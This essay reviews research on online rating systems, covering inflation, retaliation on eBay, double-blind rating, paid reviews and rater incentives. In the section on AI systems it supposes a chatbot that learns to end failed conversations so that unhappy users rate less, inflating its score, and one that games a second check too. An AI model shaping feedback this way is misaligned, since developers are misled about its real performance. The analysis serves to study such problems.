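For example, suppose half the workers are high-quality and produce good work 80% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. Let b be 0.09 and let c range evenly from 0 to 1. If all employers are honest, a bad rating lowers pay by 0.36, so only employers with c below 0.25 want to remain honest. In each round, the employers who have just received bad work reconsider whether to be honest. The honest share falls from 100% to 63%, then to 48% and 43%, and settles at 40%. The share of good ratings rises from 50% to 80%, although the work is no better. The rise is fast at first and then levels off, as Filippas and colleagues observed in real marketplaces.

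All employers tell the truth if b is large enough, and all lie if the reflected cost exceeds b for every one of them. Filippas and colleagues consider universal lying the likely outcome if employers are narrowly self-interested, because such employers gain little or nothing from being truthful.

They attribute continuing inflation to the growing harm done by a bad rating. Four stars do a worker little harm where many others have three, but much more where nearly everyone has five, so as low ratings become rarer, fewer people are willing to give them. But in the equation for Δw, the loss from a bad rating shrinks as lying spreads, from 0.36 to 0.225 in the example, because a good rating comes to mean less while a bad one means the same. Ratings still inflate, since the loss was large enough from the start to deter most employers from rating honestly, but they inflate more slowly as it shrinks.

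Adding a third outcome, disaster, to the model can make a bad rating more harmful as fewer employers report mediocre work. Only low-quality workers cause disasters, and employers always report them. Suppose half the workers are high-quality and do good work 80% of the time and mediocre work otherwise, while the rest do good work 60% of the time and cause disasters 40% of the time. If employers give mediocre work a bad rating, a third of badly rated workers are high-quality. If all employers give it a good rating instead, no badly rated workers are high-quality, and the high-quality share of well-rated workers rises from 57% to 62.5%. In this example, each employer who stops reporting mediocre work makes it more harmful for the next one to report it. This loop depends on employers continuing to report disasters. With other numbers, the value of a good rating can fall enough to outweigh the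 loop.

Filippas and colleagues predict more inflation where people rate individuals, as on Uber, than where they review films or restaurants. Their model also suggests a way to separate fear of retaliation from sympathy. Suppose a platform that has kept ratings confidential begins to publish averages, updated only after every five ratings so that workers cannot tell who gave which. Raters who only fear retaliation should rate as before, but those who dislike doing harm should give higher ratings, because a bad rating now affects the worker's prospects.

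Ratings did rise when a marketplace made this change. But publication also gives workers more reason to plead for good ratings in advance, and employers may give in even if nobody could trace a bad rating to them. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) report in *Reputation in the Long-Run* that 20% of the marketplace's employers surveyed had felt pressure to leave more positive public ratings.

### Paying raters to be honest

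If raters have too much to lose by being honest, a platform could pay them for honest ratings, but it does not know which ratings are honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes comparing raters' reports with one another, but not simply rewarding raters for agreeing. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and good products satisfy 85% of buyers while poor ones satisfy 45%. Even a dissatisfied buyer should expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to report that she was satisfied too.

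Their scheme instead treats each rating as a forecast of another rater's. If the first buyer reports dissatisfaction, the platform calculates a 54% chance that a second buyer will report satisfaction. If she reports satisfaction, the chance is 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the platform assigned, based on her report, to what the second buyer actually reports. A dissatisfied buyer scores −0.69 on average if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The platform can multiply the scores to strengthen the incentive and add a constant so that raters don't lose money overall. Honesty is then an equilibrium: each rater does best by being honest as long as the others are.

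The proof assumes that raters gain or lose nothing directly from what they report, which is false when a bad rating hurts the rater who gives it. In the example, honesty improves the rater's average score by less than a tenth of a point. If a bad rating costs the rater the equivalent of $3, each point would have to be worth well over $30 to make up for it. The platform would also need to know the size of the loss, which differs between raters and can be increased by a seller's threat.

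False praise by other raters can do even more damage. If the platform still calculates scores as if everyone were honest, a truthful complaint scores worse than a lie once about one in five dissatisfied buyers praises falsely, because the second buyer is then so likely to praise. If everyone else praises, a complaint scores −0.62 and praise scores −0.34. Larger payments then strengthen the incentive to lie. Miller and colleagues also warn that the scheme relies on a connection between one buyer's experience and the next buyer's, which a seller could break by strategically varying the quality of service.

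### When skewed ratings still inform

A skewed record can still be useful to readers who know how it is skewed. In the silence example, satisfied buyers are seven times as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones. The first seller has 20 bad ratings and 560 good ones. Multiplying the bad ratings by seven gives 140 to 560, which is the true ratio of one bad sale to four good ones.

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) models buyers who make a correction of this kind. Sellers are of high or low quality, and buyers update their beliefs about a seller after each sale by Bayes' rule. The more a sale changes the buyer's belief, the more likely the buyer is to rate it. When the model is fitted to eBay's records, the probability of a rating is 0.34 times the size of the change in belief, plus 0.74 after a good experience or 0.075 after a bad one. The model's other parameters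 come from a survey of 1,000 online shoppers. On average, they thought that 69% of new sellers were of high quality, and that high-quality sellers provide a good experience 88% of the time and low-quality sellers 49%.

With these numbers, a missing rating is evidence about the seller. After a new seller's first sale, the chance of a rating is about 77% if the experience was good and 19% if it was bad. If no rating appears, the next buyer should lower the probability that the seller is of high quality from 69% to 56%. In simulations by Hui and colleagues, buyers who reason this way identify the seller's type correctly 95% of the time after 25 sales, which produce about 17 ratings. If dissatisfied buyers were as willing to rate as satisfied ones, buyers would learn faster, and almost as fast as if everyone left a rating.

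Hui and colleagues also used eBay's records to test the link between learning and rating. As the model predicts, buyers rated a seller's later sales less often than the early ones. Buyers became more likely to leave a rating after someone mistakenly gave the seller a bad one.

Hui and colleagues' optimistic result is compatible with Filippas and colleagues' model of rating inflation because the two treat dissatisfied raters differently. Hui and colleagues assume that buyers may stay silent but never lie. If every employer lies in Filippas and colleagues' main model, good and bad workers have identical records, and no correction to the ratings would reveal which are which.

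The optimistic result also requires buyers to know which sales went unrated and how reluctant dissatisfied people are to rate, and a displayed percentage shows neither. The seller's quality must also stay the same. The two types of seller in the model differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to tell apart. Telling an 80% seller from a 90% seller with 95% accuracy would take roughly 130 sales if every buyer rated honestly. If buyers stayed silent at the rates in the earlier example, it would take about 440, even for a reader who knew exactly how often each group leaves ratings.

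### When the rated party is an AI system

The arithmetic of missing ratings applies to AI systems with little change, since it requires only that satisfied and dissatisfied people leave ratings at different rates, whether out of fear or boredom. A developer can count unrated answers and correct for the difference, but training may change the rates themselves. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users, and 70% of those satisfied users leave ratings. It then learns to end failed conversations in a way that halves the share of dissatisfied users who rate, from 10% to 5%. Its score rises from 96.6% to 98.2%, and a developer who corrects for the old rates would estimate that it satisfies 89% of users instead of 80%.

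Fear of retaliation has stricter requirements. The system must be able to identify who gave a bad rating and treat that person worse later, and the person must expect it to. An assistant that serves the same person for months and can see their ratings might meet these conditions.

Sympathy affects a rating only if the rater believes that a bad rating hurts someone. That could be a person, such as a colleague who built the tool being rated. A user who is fond of a chatbot might also hesitate to rate it badly, but one thumbs-down among millions changes the next version so little that the harm may seem negligible.

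For honest bad ratings to become harder to give, a rating's effect must also depend on how common other ratings are. Buyers do judge a seller's ratings against those of other sellers, but a training procedure that counts every thumbs-up as one point makes no such comparison. If annotators instead rank answers to the same prompt, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, they cannot inflate every rating because some answer must come last.

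Payments based on comparing raters are best suited to paid annotators, who lose little if their bad ratings make the system worse and who can judge the same answer independently. Such payments are hard to apply to users' ratings of private conversations, because no second user has seen the answer.

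## What the records of rating systems show: silence, retaliation, inflation and bought reviews

The models above assume that some people keep quiet or praise falsely when giving a bad rating would harm them. Records from eBay can test this assumption. Until spring 2007, the buyer and the seller could each rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating as soon as it arrived, so whoever rated second knew what the other had said. Buyers also had reasons to protect their own ratings, because eBay combined the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller into one score. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) describes a large sample in which about 65% of traders had both bought and sold.

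### Retaliation on eBay

Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. This was mostly because sellers' decisions to rate depended on buyers' decisions.

| | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating if the other side has not yet rated | 68.4% | 51.4% |
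| Chance of rating if the other side has rated | 74.1% | 87.4% |
| Agreement between the two ratings when this side rates second | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The last row gives Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that is 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rank every case alike. The ratings agreed much more closely when sellers rated second, which suggests that many sellers were responding to the buyer's rating as well as to the sale. A sale that goes wrong may annoy both people and make their ratings agree, but it would do so whoever rated first. But traders choose when to rate, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of sale in which sellers wait for the buyer to rate first.

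The speed of the responses is harder to explain without retaliation. When sellers gave a negative rating, the median delay was 0.77 days if they had received a negative rating and 2.98 days if they had received a positive one. The first figure covers only sellers who gave a negative rating in return, so it doesn't mean a typical seller answered every complaint within a day.

Bolton and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of a buyer's risk of retaliation. Here, a critical rating is one that was neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Among sales where both sides rated and the buyer went first, more than four in five sellers responded to a critical rating with one of their own, while fewer than one in a thousand responded critically to a positive rating. Most buyers who gave a critical rating second had waited until the seller had rated them positively, when the seller could no longer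 retaliate.

*Last Minute Feedback* (Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, 2006) reports a much lower figure. In records of about 2.5 million eBay auctions, only about 37% of negative first ratings drew a negative reply, while 71% of positive ones drew a positive reply. The two results are compatible because the 37% is a share of all negative first ratings, including those where the second person never rated, which was the most common outcome. It also covers buyers' replies to sellers. Most buyers who complained therefore escaped retaliation, but sellers who did respond were very likely to retaliate.

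The low figure may be a result of fear of retaliation. Traders had 90 days to rate each other, and one eBay user advised others to wait until the last few hours before leaving a negative rating, so that the other person would have no time to respond. Klein and colleagues found in the records that people left positive ratings early and negative ones late, and that the share of negative ratings rose sharply as the deadline approached. Later first ratings were also less likely to get a reply. Late parcels can cause late complaints too, but they are a poor explanation for a cluster of complaints just before the deadline.

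Sellers may have retaliated to discourage later buyers from complaining, since those buyers could see in a seller's history that complaints brought reprisals. A negative rating of the buyer also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would remove ratings if both people agreed to withdraw them. Some sellers may simply have been angry. The records show what sellers did and how quickly, but not why.

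Mutual rating also helped to get successful sales recorded, because sellers often wrote to satisfied buyers to say that they had left a positive rating and would like one in return. eBay sold a tool, for $15.99 a month, that could return positive ratings automatically. But the same habit made the absence of bad ratings hard to interpret. In a sample of more than 740,000 eBay users, 67% had only positive ratings among those that counted towards their percentage.

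### What missing ratings conceal

If we know what share of satisfied people leave ratings, we can use the number of positive ratings to work out how many people were satisfied. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2008) developed this idea using 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins, in which 67.8% of buyers left a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers leave 67 positive ratings for every 100 sales, and that 85% of satisfied buyers leave a rating. Then about 79 buyers were satisfied (67/0.85), and about 21 were not.

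Nobody can observe the 85% directly, because a silent buyer's satisfaction is unknown. Dellarocas and Wood estimate such rates from patterns in the two sides' ratings, including how often both people rate, how often only one does, and who rates first. Different combinations of hidden dissatisfaction and rating habits make different patterns common, so one can look for the combination that best reproduces the records. Bolton and colleagues report that, by this estimate, buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales.

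This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rating habits. In the illustration, if satisfied buyers rated 75% of the time, only 11% of buyers would be dissatisfied, and if they rated 95% of the time, almost 30% would be. "At least mildly dissatisfied" also covers a buyer whose coin was slightly duller than the photograph, who might stay silent because the problem seemed too small to report. The estimate is therefore better evidence that dissatisfied buyers stay silent than that they do so out of fear.

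Other evidence on eBay has the same ambiguity. In a field experiment that Bolton and colleagues cite, sellers who kept an unfair share of the gains from a sale received significantly fewer ratings than those who shared them fairly. The unhappy buyers may have feared retaliation, or they may have wanted nothing more to do with the seller. Another study used the timing of ratings to estimate that traders made their rating depend on the other person's 20 to 23% of the time.

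MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace that eBay had bought, kept ratings hidden until 21 days after a sale. Bolton and colleagues found that 18.7% of buyers' ratings there were critical, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site, although buyers rated almost as often. Hiding the ratings may explain some of this difference by reducing buyers' fear of retaliation. But Brazilian buyers may also have had worse experiences with the post or with payments, or different customs about what deserves a complaint. The two marketplaces differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of fear.

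Amazon's German site removed the threat of retaliation in another way, by hiding sellers' ratings of buyers from other sellers. Buyers there gave the top score in 81.5% of their ratings, so their ratings varied more than those on eBay. But a small survey of sellers suggests that buyers rated only about 41% of sales. Some satisfied buyers may not have bothered to leave a rating because they had no prospect of getting one in return.

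Researchers disagree about whether sellers can also discourage criticism by answering it in public. Filippas and colleagues describe two studies of managers' replies to hotel reviews. One found that after hotels began to reply, they received fewer but longer negative reviews, perhaps because dissatisfied guests no longer left short complaints that they couldn't defend. The other found that replies encouraged negative reviews, because guests took them as a sign that the hotel was paying attention. Hotels tend to start replying after their ratings have fallen, so it is hard to interpret a comparison of their reviews before and after they start.

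### How one marketplace's ratings rose

Ratings in the eBay records were already very high, but Filippas and colleagues obtained records from an online labour marketplace that go back to when its ratings were more varied. Employers there hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, and score them from one to five stars on six aspects of the job, including skill and keeping to schedule. The marketplace has a double-blind rule, so a worker can't retaliate against a bad rating by leaving one. Nearly 82% of employers leave a rating, so missing ratings hide less than they did on eBay.

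The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with about half of that increase in 2007. Over the whole period, the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Filippas and colleagues also found rising ratings in four other marketplaces, for remote work, home stays, short-term equipment rentals and local services. All five prevent people from retaliating through ratings, so the kind of retaliation seen on eBay can't explain the rise.

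Two earlier studies that they cite found the opposite trend in Amazon's product reviews, which became less favourable over time. This fits their view that raters are gentler with individuals than with products, but there are other possible explanations, such as a product's keenest buyers tending to buy it first.

Ratings may also rise because the work has improved. Bad workers may leave, good ones may gain experience, and the marketplace may get better at matching workers with employers. To tell these improvements apart from inflation, Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of satisfaction, on which employers had less reason to be kind. If better work explains the rise, both measures should increase.

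The first such measure was a private rating. For a time, the marketplace also asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not". Yet among those who said "definitely not", 28.4% gave the worker four stars or more in public, and 15.7% gave a score at or near the maximum. Among those who said "probably not", about 69% gave at least four stars. Across both groups, about half gave four stars or more.

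Some of these employers may have been honest both times, since a designer can do good work and still be too slow or too expensive to hire again. But employers who privately said they would definitely rehire a worker almost never gave a low public rating, so when the two ratings disagreed, the public one was almost always more favorable. From June 2014, employers instead privately rated how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly, and the gap between them grew by 3.5 percentage points.

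The difference between the two questions could explain the gap at any one time, but not why it grew. Employers might instead have become harsher in private while the work improved. Filippas and colleagues further tested this and other explanations, and concluded that lower standards in public were more likely.

### Using reviewers' words to measure inflation

Private ratings covered only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues studied the full record using the comments that employers wrote alongside their scores. They trained a statistical model on comments from a narrow window early in the record to predict the number of stars from the words. The model's predictions for later comments estimate the scores that the same words would have earned under the early standards.

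The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars over about ten years, while the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. More favourable comments therefore accompanied 0.29 stars of the 0.90-star increase. Filippas and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.61 stars, 67.7% of the increase, to inflation.

They consider this a lower bound, because written praise can inflate too. If employers now write "great" where they once wrote "good", the model will wrongly score the warmer word as greater satisfaction. There is some evidence of this, since comments became more favourable in months when private ratings were falling.

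In a simpler test that needs no model, Filippas and colleagues compared the scores that came with identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Scores also rose for common phrases of praise, such as "good job", so looser language cannot easily explain both changes. If employers had begun to use "terrible" for work that was merely disappointing, the scores that came with it would have risen. But if they had also become freer with praise, they would have written "good job" about worse work, and the scores that came with that phrase should have fallen.

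The estimate has varied between versions of the study. In the 2017 version, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards. The 67.7% comes from the December 2020 version, and in the abstract of the 2022 journal version they attribute "much of" the rise to inflation without giving a percentage. We can be confident that inflation was substantial, but none of these percentages can be assumed to hold for other marketplaces.

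Public accounts of the research have sometimes overstated the evidence. *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Filippas as saying that ratings rose and that "it's not because people are more satisfied". But by the 2020 estimate, about a third of the increase came with more favourable comments.

Developers of AI systems could similarly compare users' thumbs-up with a second measure, such as the wording of users' later messages or whether users had to redo the work themselves. If the thumbs-up became more frequent while the second measure stayed flat, the ratings might be inflating. The comparison would stop being useful if training also rewarded the system for improving the second measure, because the system could then learn to game both.

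### When private ratings became public

The marketplace began publishing averages of its private ratings in March 2015, after collecting them for ten months. Such a change can help distinguish sympathy from fear of retaliation. Workers could not tell which employer had given which rating, unless all five employers in a batch had given the lowest score.

Average private ratings had been falling, but they began to rise as soon as they had public consequences. The tone of written comments changed little, so the work probably did not suddenly improve.

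Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were reluctant to hurt workers. Their finding is the most direct evidence that anonymity alone does not prevent inflation. However, the marketplace made the change for everyone at once, so no workers remained under the old rule for comparison. The written comments partly make up for this, but they can't be used to distinguish an employer's own sympathy from pressure by workers.

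Drivers for ride-hailing services sometimes openly pressure passengers to give high ratings. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver in California who posted a guide to the star ratings in his car. Beside four stars he had written, "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". The guide told passengers that a rating they might have meant as mild praise could threaten his job. In early 2017, according to a study that Filippas and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago received five stars. Passengers may well have been satisfied with most of those trips, but the scores don't distinguish them from trips that passengers merely tolerated.

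### What a good rating is worth

Sellers' efforts to influence ratings make more sense if good ratings bring in money. It is hard to measure how much, because sellers with good ratings tend to do other things well too. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) studies a case in which established sellers suddenly lost their ratings for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In March 2015, the operators of Evolution, one of the two largest online markets for illegal drugs, shut it down and stole their users' money. Many of its sellers moved to the other large market, Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings.

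The researchers could still recognise these sellers because each one published a unique encryption key for customers to use. After the move, the sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average, with the largest drop after seven to nine weeks. The effect disappeared after about three months, roughly the time a new seller needed to build up a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculate an average revenue loss of about $4,800 per seller.

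Studies of legal marketplaces have often found smaller effects of ratings on price, though good ratings also tend to go with more sales. Buyers of illegal drugs can't sue a seller, so they may depend on ratings more than eBay's customers do. Simple comparisons within Eschenbaum and Liebert's data also showed little or no effect, even though the forced move showed a substantial one. An analyst who relied on such comparisons might underestimate how much sellers gain from gaming their ratings.

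### Bought and faked reviews

A seller can buy fake ratings instead of influencing honest raters. Researchers rarely see the payment, so they look for places where faking would be easier or more profitable and test whether suspicious ratings are more common there. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Filippas and colleagues explain that only customers could post on Expedia, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. A hotel's quality should affect its reviews on both sites, so a systematic difference between them may reveal fakes.

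Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on two websites and found that hotels with more to gain from faking, such as independent hotels, had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Their neighbours had relatively more one-star reviews, which suggests that some hotels were also faking bad reviews of their competitors. This pattern across many hotels can't show that any particular review was fake. Honest users of the two websites may also differ, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why hotels with such neighbours had worse reviews.

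Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. As Filippas and colleagues summarise the study, such reviews became more common over time, and restaurants used them to improve their own reputations and to harm competitors. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. The filter is an imperfect test of whether a review is fake, since it may catch honest new reviewers and miss skilled fakers.

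For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) observed the trade more directly by following private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds to people who bought a product and gave it five stars. They then tracked the products' ratings and sales. Ratings rose while the sellers were recruiting, but the rise was short-lived. Using a temporary change in how Amazon policed reviews, they also found that manipulation caused a large increase in sales.

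Sherry He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, particularly for new products. Sellers might defend the practice as a way to advertise good but unknown products, but in that case honest buyers should have confirmed the paid reviews and ratings should have held up. Most of the sellers seem instead to have been promoting products that disappointed real customers.

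These cases show that accepting ratings only from customers isn't enough, because a marketplace can't tell a buyer who receives a secret refund from any other customer. Filippas and colleagues argue that their labour marketplace avoids such fraud because only employers can rate and larger contracts count for more. Weighting by value makes faking ratings more expensive, since a worker would have to put larger sums through the marketplace and pay its fees on them, but faking is still possible.

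In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued a rule on reviews, which took effect that October. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-generated reviews. Businesses also may not offer payment on condition that a review is positive or negative. The rule also forbids them to use intimidation or baseless legal threats to prevent or remove negative reviews. If a website hides reviews because they are negative, it may not present the rest as most or all of those it received.

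The rule covers payment, deceit and threats, which leave evidence that a regulator can look for. A dissatisfied customer who stays silent to avoid an argument, or gives five stars out of pity, distorts the record without breaking the rule. AI-written text also makes inflation harder to measure, because researchers infer what an employer felt from the employer's words, and those words are weaker evidence if a language model chose them.

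### Raters who depend on the rated party

In some markets, the rated party pays the rater openly. Companies and governments that borrow by issuing bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. An agency that gives a harsh rating may lose the customer's fees to a competitor. It also has a reason to be accurate, because investors may stop relying on an agency whose ratings prove wrong.

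The agencies once charged investors instead, and the two largest switched to charging issuers at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings before and after the second switch. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

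Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the difference between their ratings can't be explained by one agency rating safer companies. The change could still have other causes, since Standard & Poor's chose when to adopt the new system, and a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. But the difference existed when the agencies had different kinds of customers and disappeared once they had the same kind, as one would expect if payment influenced the ratings.

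At universities, students rate their teachers and teachers grade their students, so a teacher might earn better evaluations by marking generously. A simple comparison of evaluations and grades can't detect this, because good teaching should raise both and stronger students may choose certain teachers.

Carrell and West (2010) avoided both difficulties in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students at random to teachers of its core courses and gave all students in a course the same exams. Students also had to take more advanced courses afterwards, so Carrell and West could see how long the benefits of good teaching lasted.

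Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course tended to receive better evaluations. But those students tended to do worse in later courses, and so did the students of better-rated teachers. Students sat common exams, so lenient marking by individual teachers is unlikely to explain the pattern. The students seem to have rewarded a real but short-lived benefit, perhaps from teaching that focused on the exam over deeper understanding.

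An AI tutor that learns from ratings at the end of each lesson could face the same problem, even if every pupil rated honestly and felt no pressure. Its developer would need to measure what pupils could do months later. But the academy's records do not show that any teacher chose a shallower method to win good evaluations. Random assignment made the teachers' students comparable, but nobody randomly varied how much a teacher stood to gain from being popular.

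## Experiments that changed the rules of rating

eBay's records show that sellers retaliated against buyers who complained, but not what those buyers would have said if sellers had been unable to retaliate. To find that out, someone has to change the rules, preferably for some people and not others. In April 2007, Bolton and colleagues did this in a laboratory in Cologne, where 192 students traded an imaginary good for real money. The researchers were also advising eBay, which was considering two ways to reduce retaliation.

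### A market in the laboratory

The market ran for 60 rounds. In each round, a computer formed groups of one seller and three buyers, and told each buyer how much the good would be worth to them at 100% quality, from 100 to 300 points. The buyers bid, and the winner paid roughly the second-highest bid. The seller then chose the quality of the good, from 0 to 100%, at a cost of one point for each percentage point. Suppose a buyer who valued the good at 250 points won it for 150. If the seller delivered 80% quality, the buyer received a good worth 200 points and gained 50, while the seller kept 70. If the seller delivered nothing, the seller kept all 150 points and the buyer lost 150.

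Participants changed roles from round to round, so a bad rating that someone received as a buyer could drive away customers later. The computer transferred the payment automatically, which meant that buyers could not misbehave and that sellers had no honest grounds for rating them badly. Each student traded under one of three rules:

- **Open:** both sides could rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and a person who had not yet rated could see the other's rating and respond to it.
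- **Double-blind:** both sides gave the same ratings at the same moment, with no chance to respond.
- **One-sided addition:** the open ratings remained, but buyers could also score the quality from one to five, and sellers saw only the average of these scores.

For goods of the same quality and price, buyers who left a rating were about eight percentage points more likely to leave a critical one under either new rule than under the open rule. The difference came from goods with quality between 40% and 99%. Buyers condemned very poor goods under every rule, so the open rule mainly suppressed milder complaints. The increase is easy to explain under the double-blind rule but more puzzling under the one-sided rule, where sellers could still see the ordinary ratings and retaliate.

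The new rules also made a seller's record a better guide to future behaviour. Under the open rule, a seller with ten more positive ratings than negative ones had about a 50% chance of delivering at least 90% quality. Under both new rules, the chance was about 80%. Buyers could therefore expect to gain from trading with a seller whose score was 1, compared with 6 under the open rule.

Better information should lead buyers to bid more for reliable sellers, and so give sellers a reason to be reliable. Bolton and colleagues measured the result as efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved. Efficiency was 47% under the open rule, with most of the loss due to low quality. It was 27% higher under the one-sided rule, or about 60%, and both quality and prices rose. It was 16% higher under the double-blind rule, but with only eight independent groups of traders for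 each rule, a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence for double-blind rating is therefore weaker, but the experiment doesn't establish that the one-sided rule works better.

The one-sided score also had five levels instead of three, so its advantage might have come from the finer scale. Bolton and colleagues checked this by converting the scores to three levels. The converted scores still helped to predict quality, but the five-level scores added further information, so secrecy and the finer scale both seem to have contributed.

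Some of the benefits were probably larger in the laboratory than they would be on a real platform. On a real platform with double-blind rating, a seller who expects a bad rating can delay its publication by not rating the buyer, and can keep trading until the deadline. Sellers in the laboratory could not do this. Every buyer in the experiment also became a seller, so they had more to fear from retaliation than someone who only shops on eBay.

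### Double-blind rating on real platforms

RentACoder, a website where people hired programmers, switched from open to double-blind rating in May 2005 because it was worried about retaliation. Bolton and colleagues studied 192,392 projects, from 15 months under the old rule and 21 months under the new one. They found that the average correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21.

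But the average ratings that programmers and their customers received did not change significantly. If fear had been suppressing many complaints, the averages should have fallen, unless the work improved at the same time. The sharp fall in correlation is strong evidence that people had been responding to each other's ratings, but weaker evidence that they became more candid once they could no longer do so.

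Buyers on MercadoLivre, which also hid ratings, complained far more often than eBay's American buyers, but this may be because buyers and sellers were describing the same failed sales, rather than because buyers had less fear of retaliation. MercadoLivre's sellers were even harsher than its buyers, giving critical ratings 29.2% of the time, against 1.2% for eBay's American sellers. Fear can hardly explain that difference, because American sellers usually rated after the buyer, when they no longer risked retaliation. When a Brazilian buyer and seller both left ratings, the ratings also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.79, even though neither could see what the other had written.

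*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomised experiment within Airbnb, a home-rental marketplace, so its results don't depend on comparing one marketplace with another. In one group, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the other, Airbnb hid reviews until both guest and host had written one or the deadline had passed. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of praise for praise, and ratings fell as a result. But the fall was small, and the researchers found no sign that the more honest reviews steered guests away from worse hosts.

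The small effect at Airbnb is consistent with the large fall in correlation at RentACoder, because a rule can stop people from copying each other's ratings while leaving most ratings positive, if most people were satisfied or had other reasons to be kind. The Airbnb result is the better guide to what double-blind rating does by itself, because its two groups used the same platform at the same time.

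### eBay removes the seller's reply

eBay chose the one-sided addition. From spring 2007, a buyer who left an ordinary rating could also give the seller one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, speed of delivery and delivery charges. eBay published only averages over the past 12 months, and only after a seller had received at least ten such ratings, so sellers could not tell which buyer had given which stars.

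Bolton and colleagues compared ordinary ratings with star ratings for 27,759 sellers. Most sellers had only positive ordinary ratings, but very few had a perfect five-star average. Some buyers also used the stars to complain in secret. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller an average of one star still left a positive ordinary rating, as did 30% of those who gave two stars.

This strategy protected buyers from retaliation. Among buyers who gave one star, sellers retaliated against 0.4% of those whose ordinary rating was positive and 47% of those whose ordinary rating was negative. But averages of one or two stars made up less than 2% of the total, so few buyers can have been hiding serious complaints this way.

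The ordinary ratings hardly changed and retaliation continued, so in May 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative or neutral ratings.

Such a change is hard to judge from the ordinary ratings alone, because buyers who feel free to complain may give worse ratings to sellers who have not changed. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, avoided this problem by using the star ratings, which buyers could give anonymously both before and after the ban. A rise in stars would therefore suggest that sellers were treating buyers better.

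The researchers followed about 15,000 eBay users and found that the ban raised sellers' average star rating by 0.058, from 4.706. Most sellers' averages lay very close together, so this increase was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median ratings gained 0.090 stars, while the others gained 0.032.

Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers stopped trading, which suggests that bad sellers improved instead of leaving the market. They also read 470 negative comments from before the ban. The most common complaints were about poor communication (43%) and items that never arrived (38%), problems that most sellers could fix easily. Klein and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked mainly by making sellers behave better.

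Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, used eBay's complete records of electronics sales and reached a different conclusion. They agree that buyers had better experiences after the ban, with negative ratings falling by 50%, ratings of one or two stars by 19%, and disputes that buyers took to eBay by 17%. But they attribute 49 to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers losing trade or leaving.

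One example shows how they divided the credit. Suppose seller A makes 40% of sales and disappoints 10% of its buyers, while seller B makes 60% and disappoints 5%. Overall, 7% of sales disappoint the buyer. After the change, A's share falls to 20% with no improvement in service, while B's share rises to 80% and B disappoints only 1% of its buyers. The overall rate falls to 2.8%.

If the market shares had stayed the same, B's better service would have reduced the rate to 4.6%, which is 57% of the improvement and leaves 43% for the shift in trade from A to B. But if the quality of service had stayed the same, the shift in trade would have reduced the rate only to 6%, or 24% of the improvement. The split depends on which change one considers first, because part of the benefit came from buyers moving to a seller who was also improving. The range of 49 to 77% for the share due to better service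 covers both methods and three measures of bad service.

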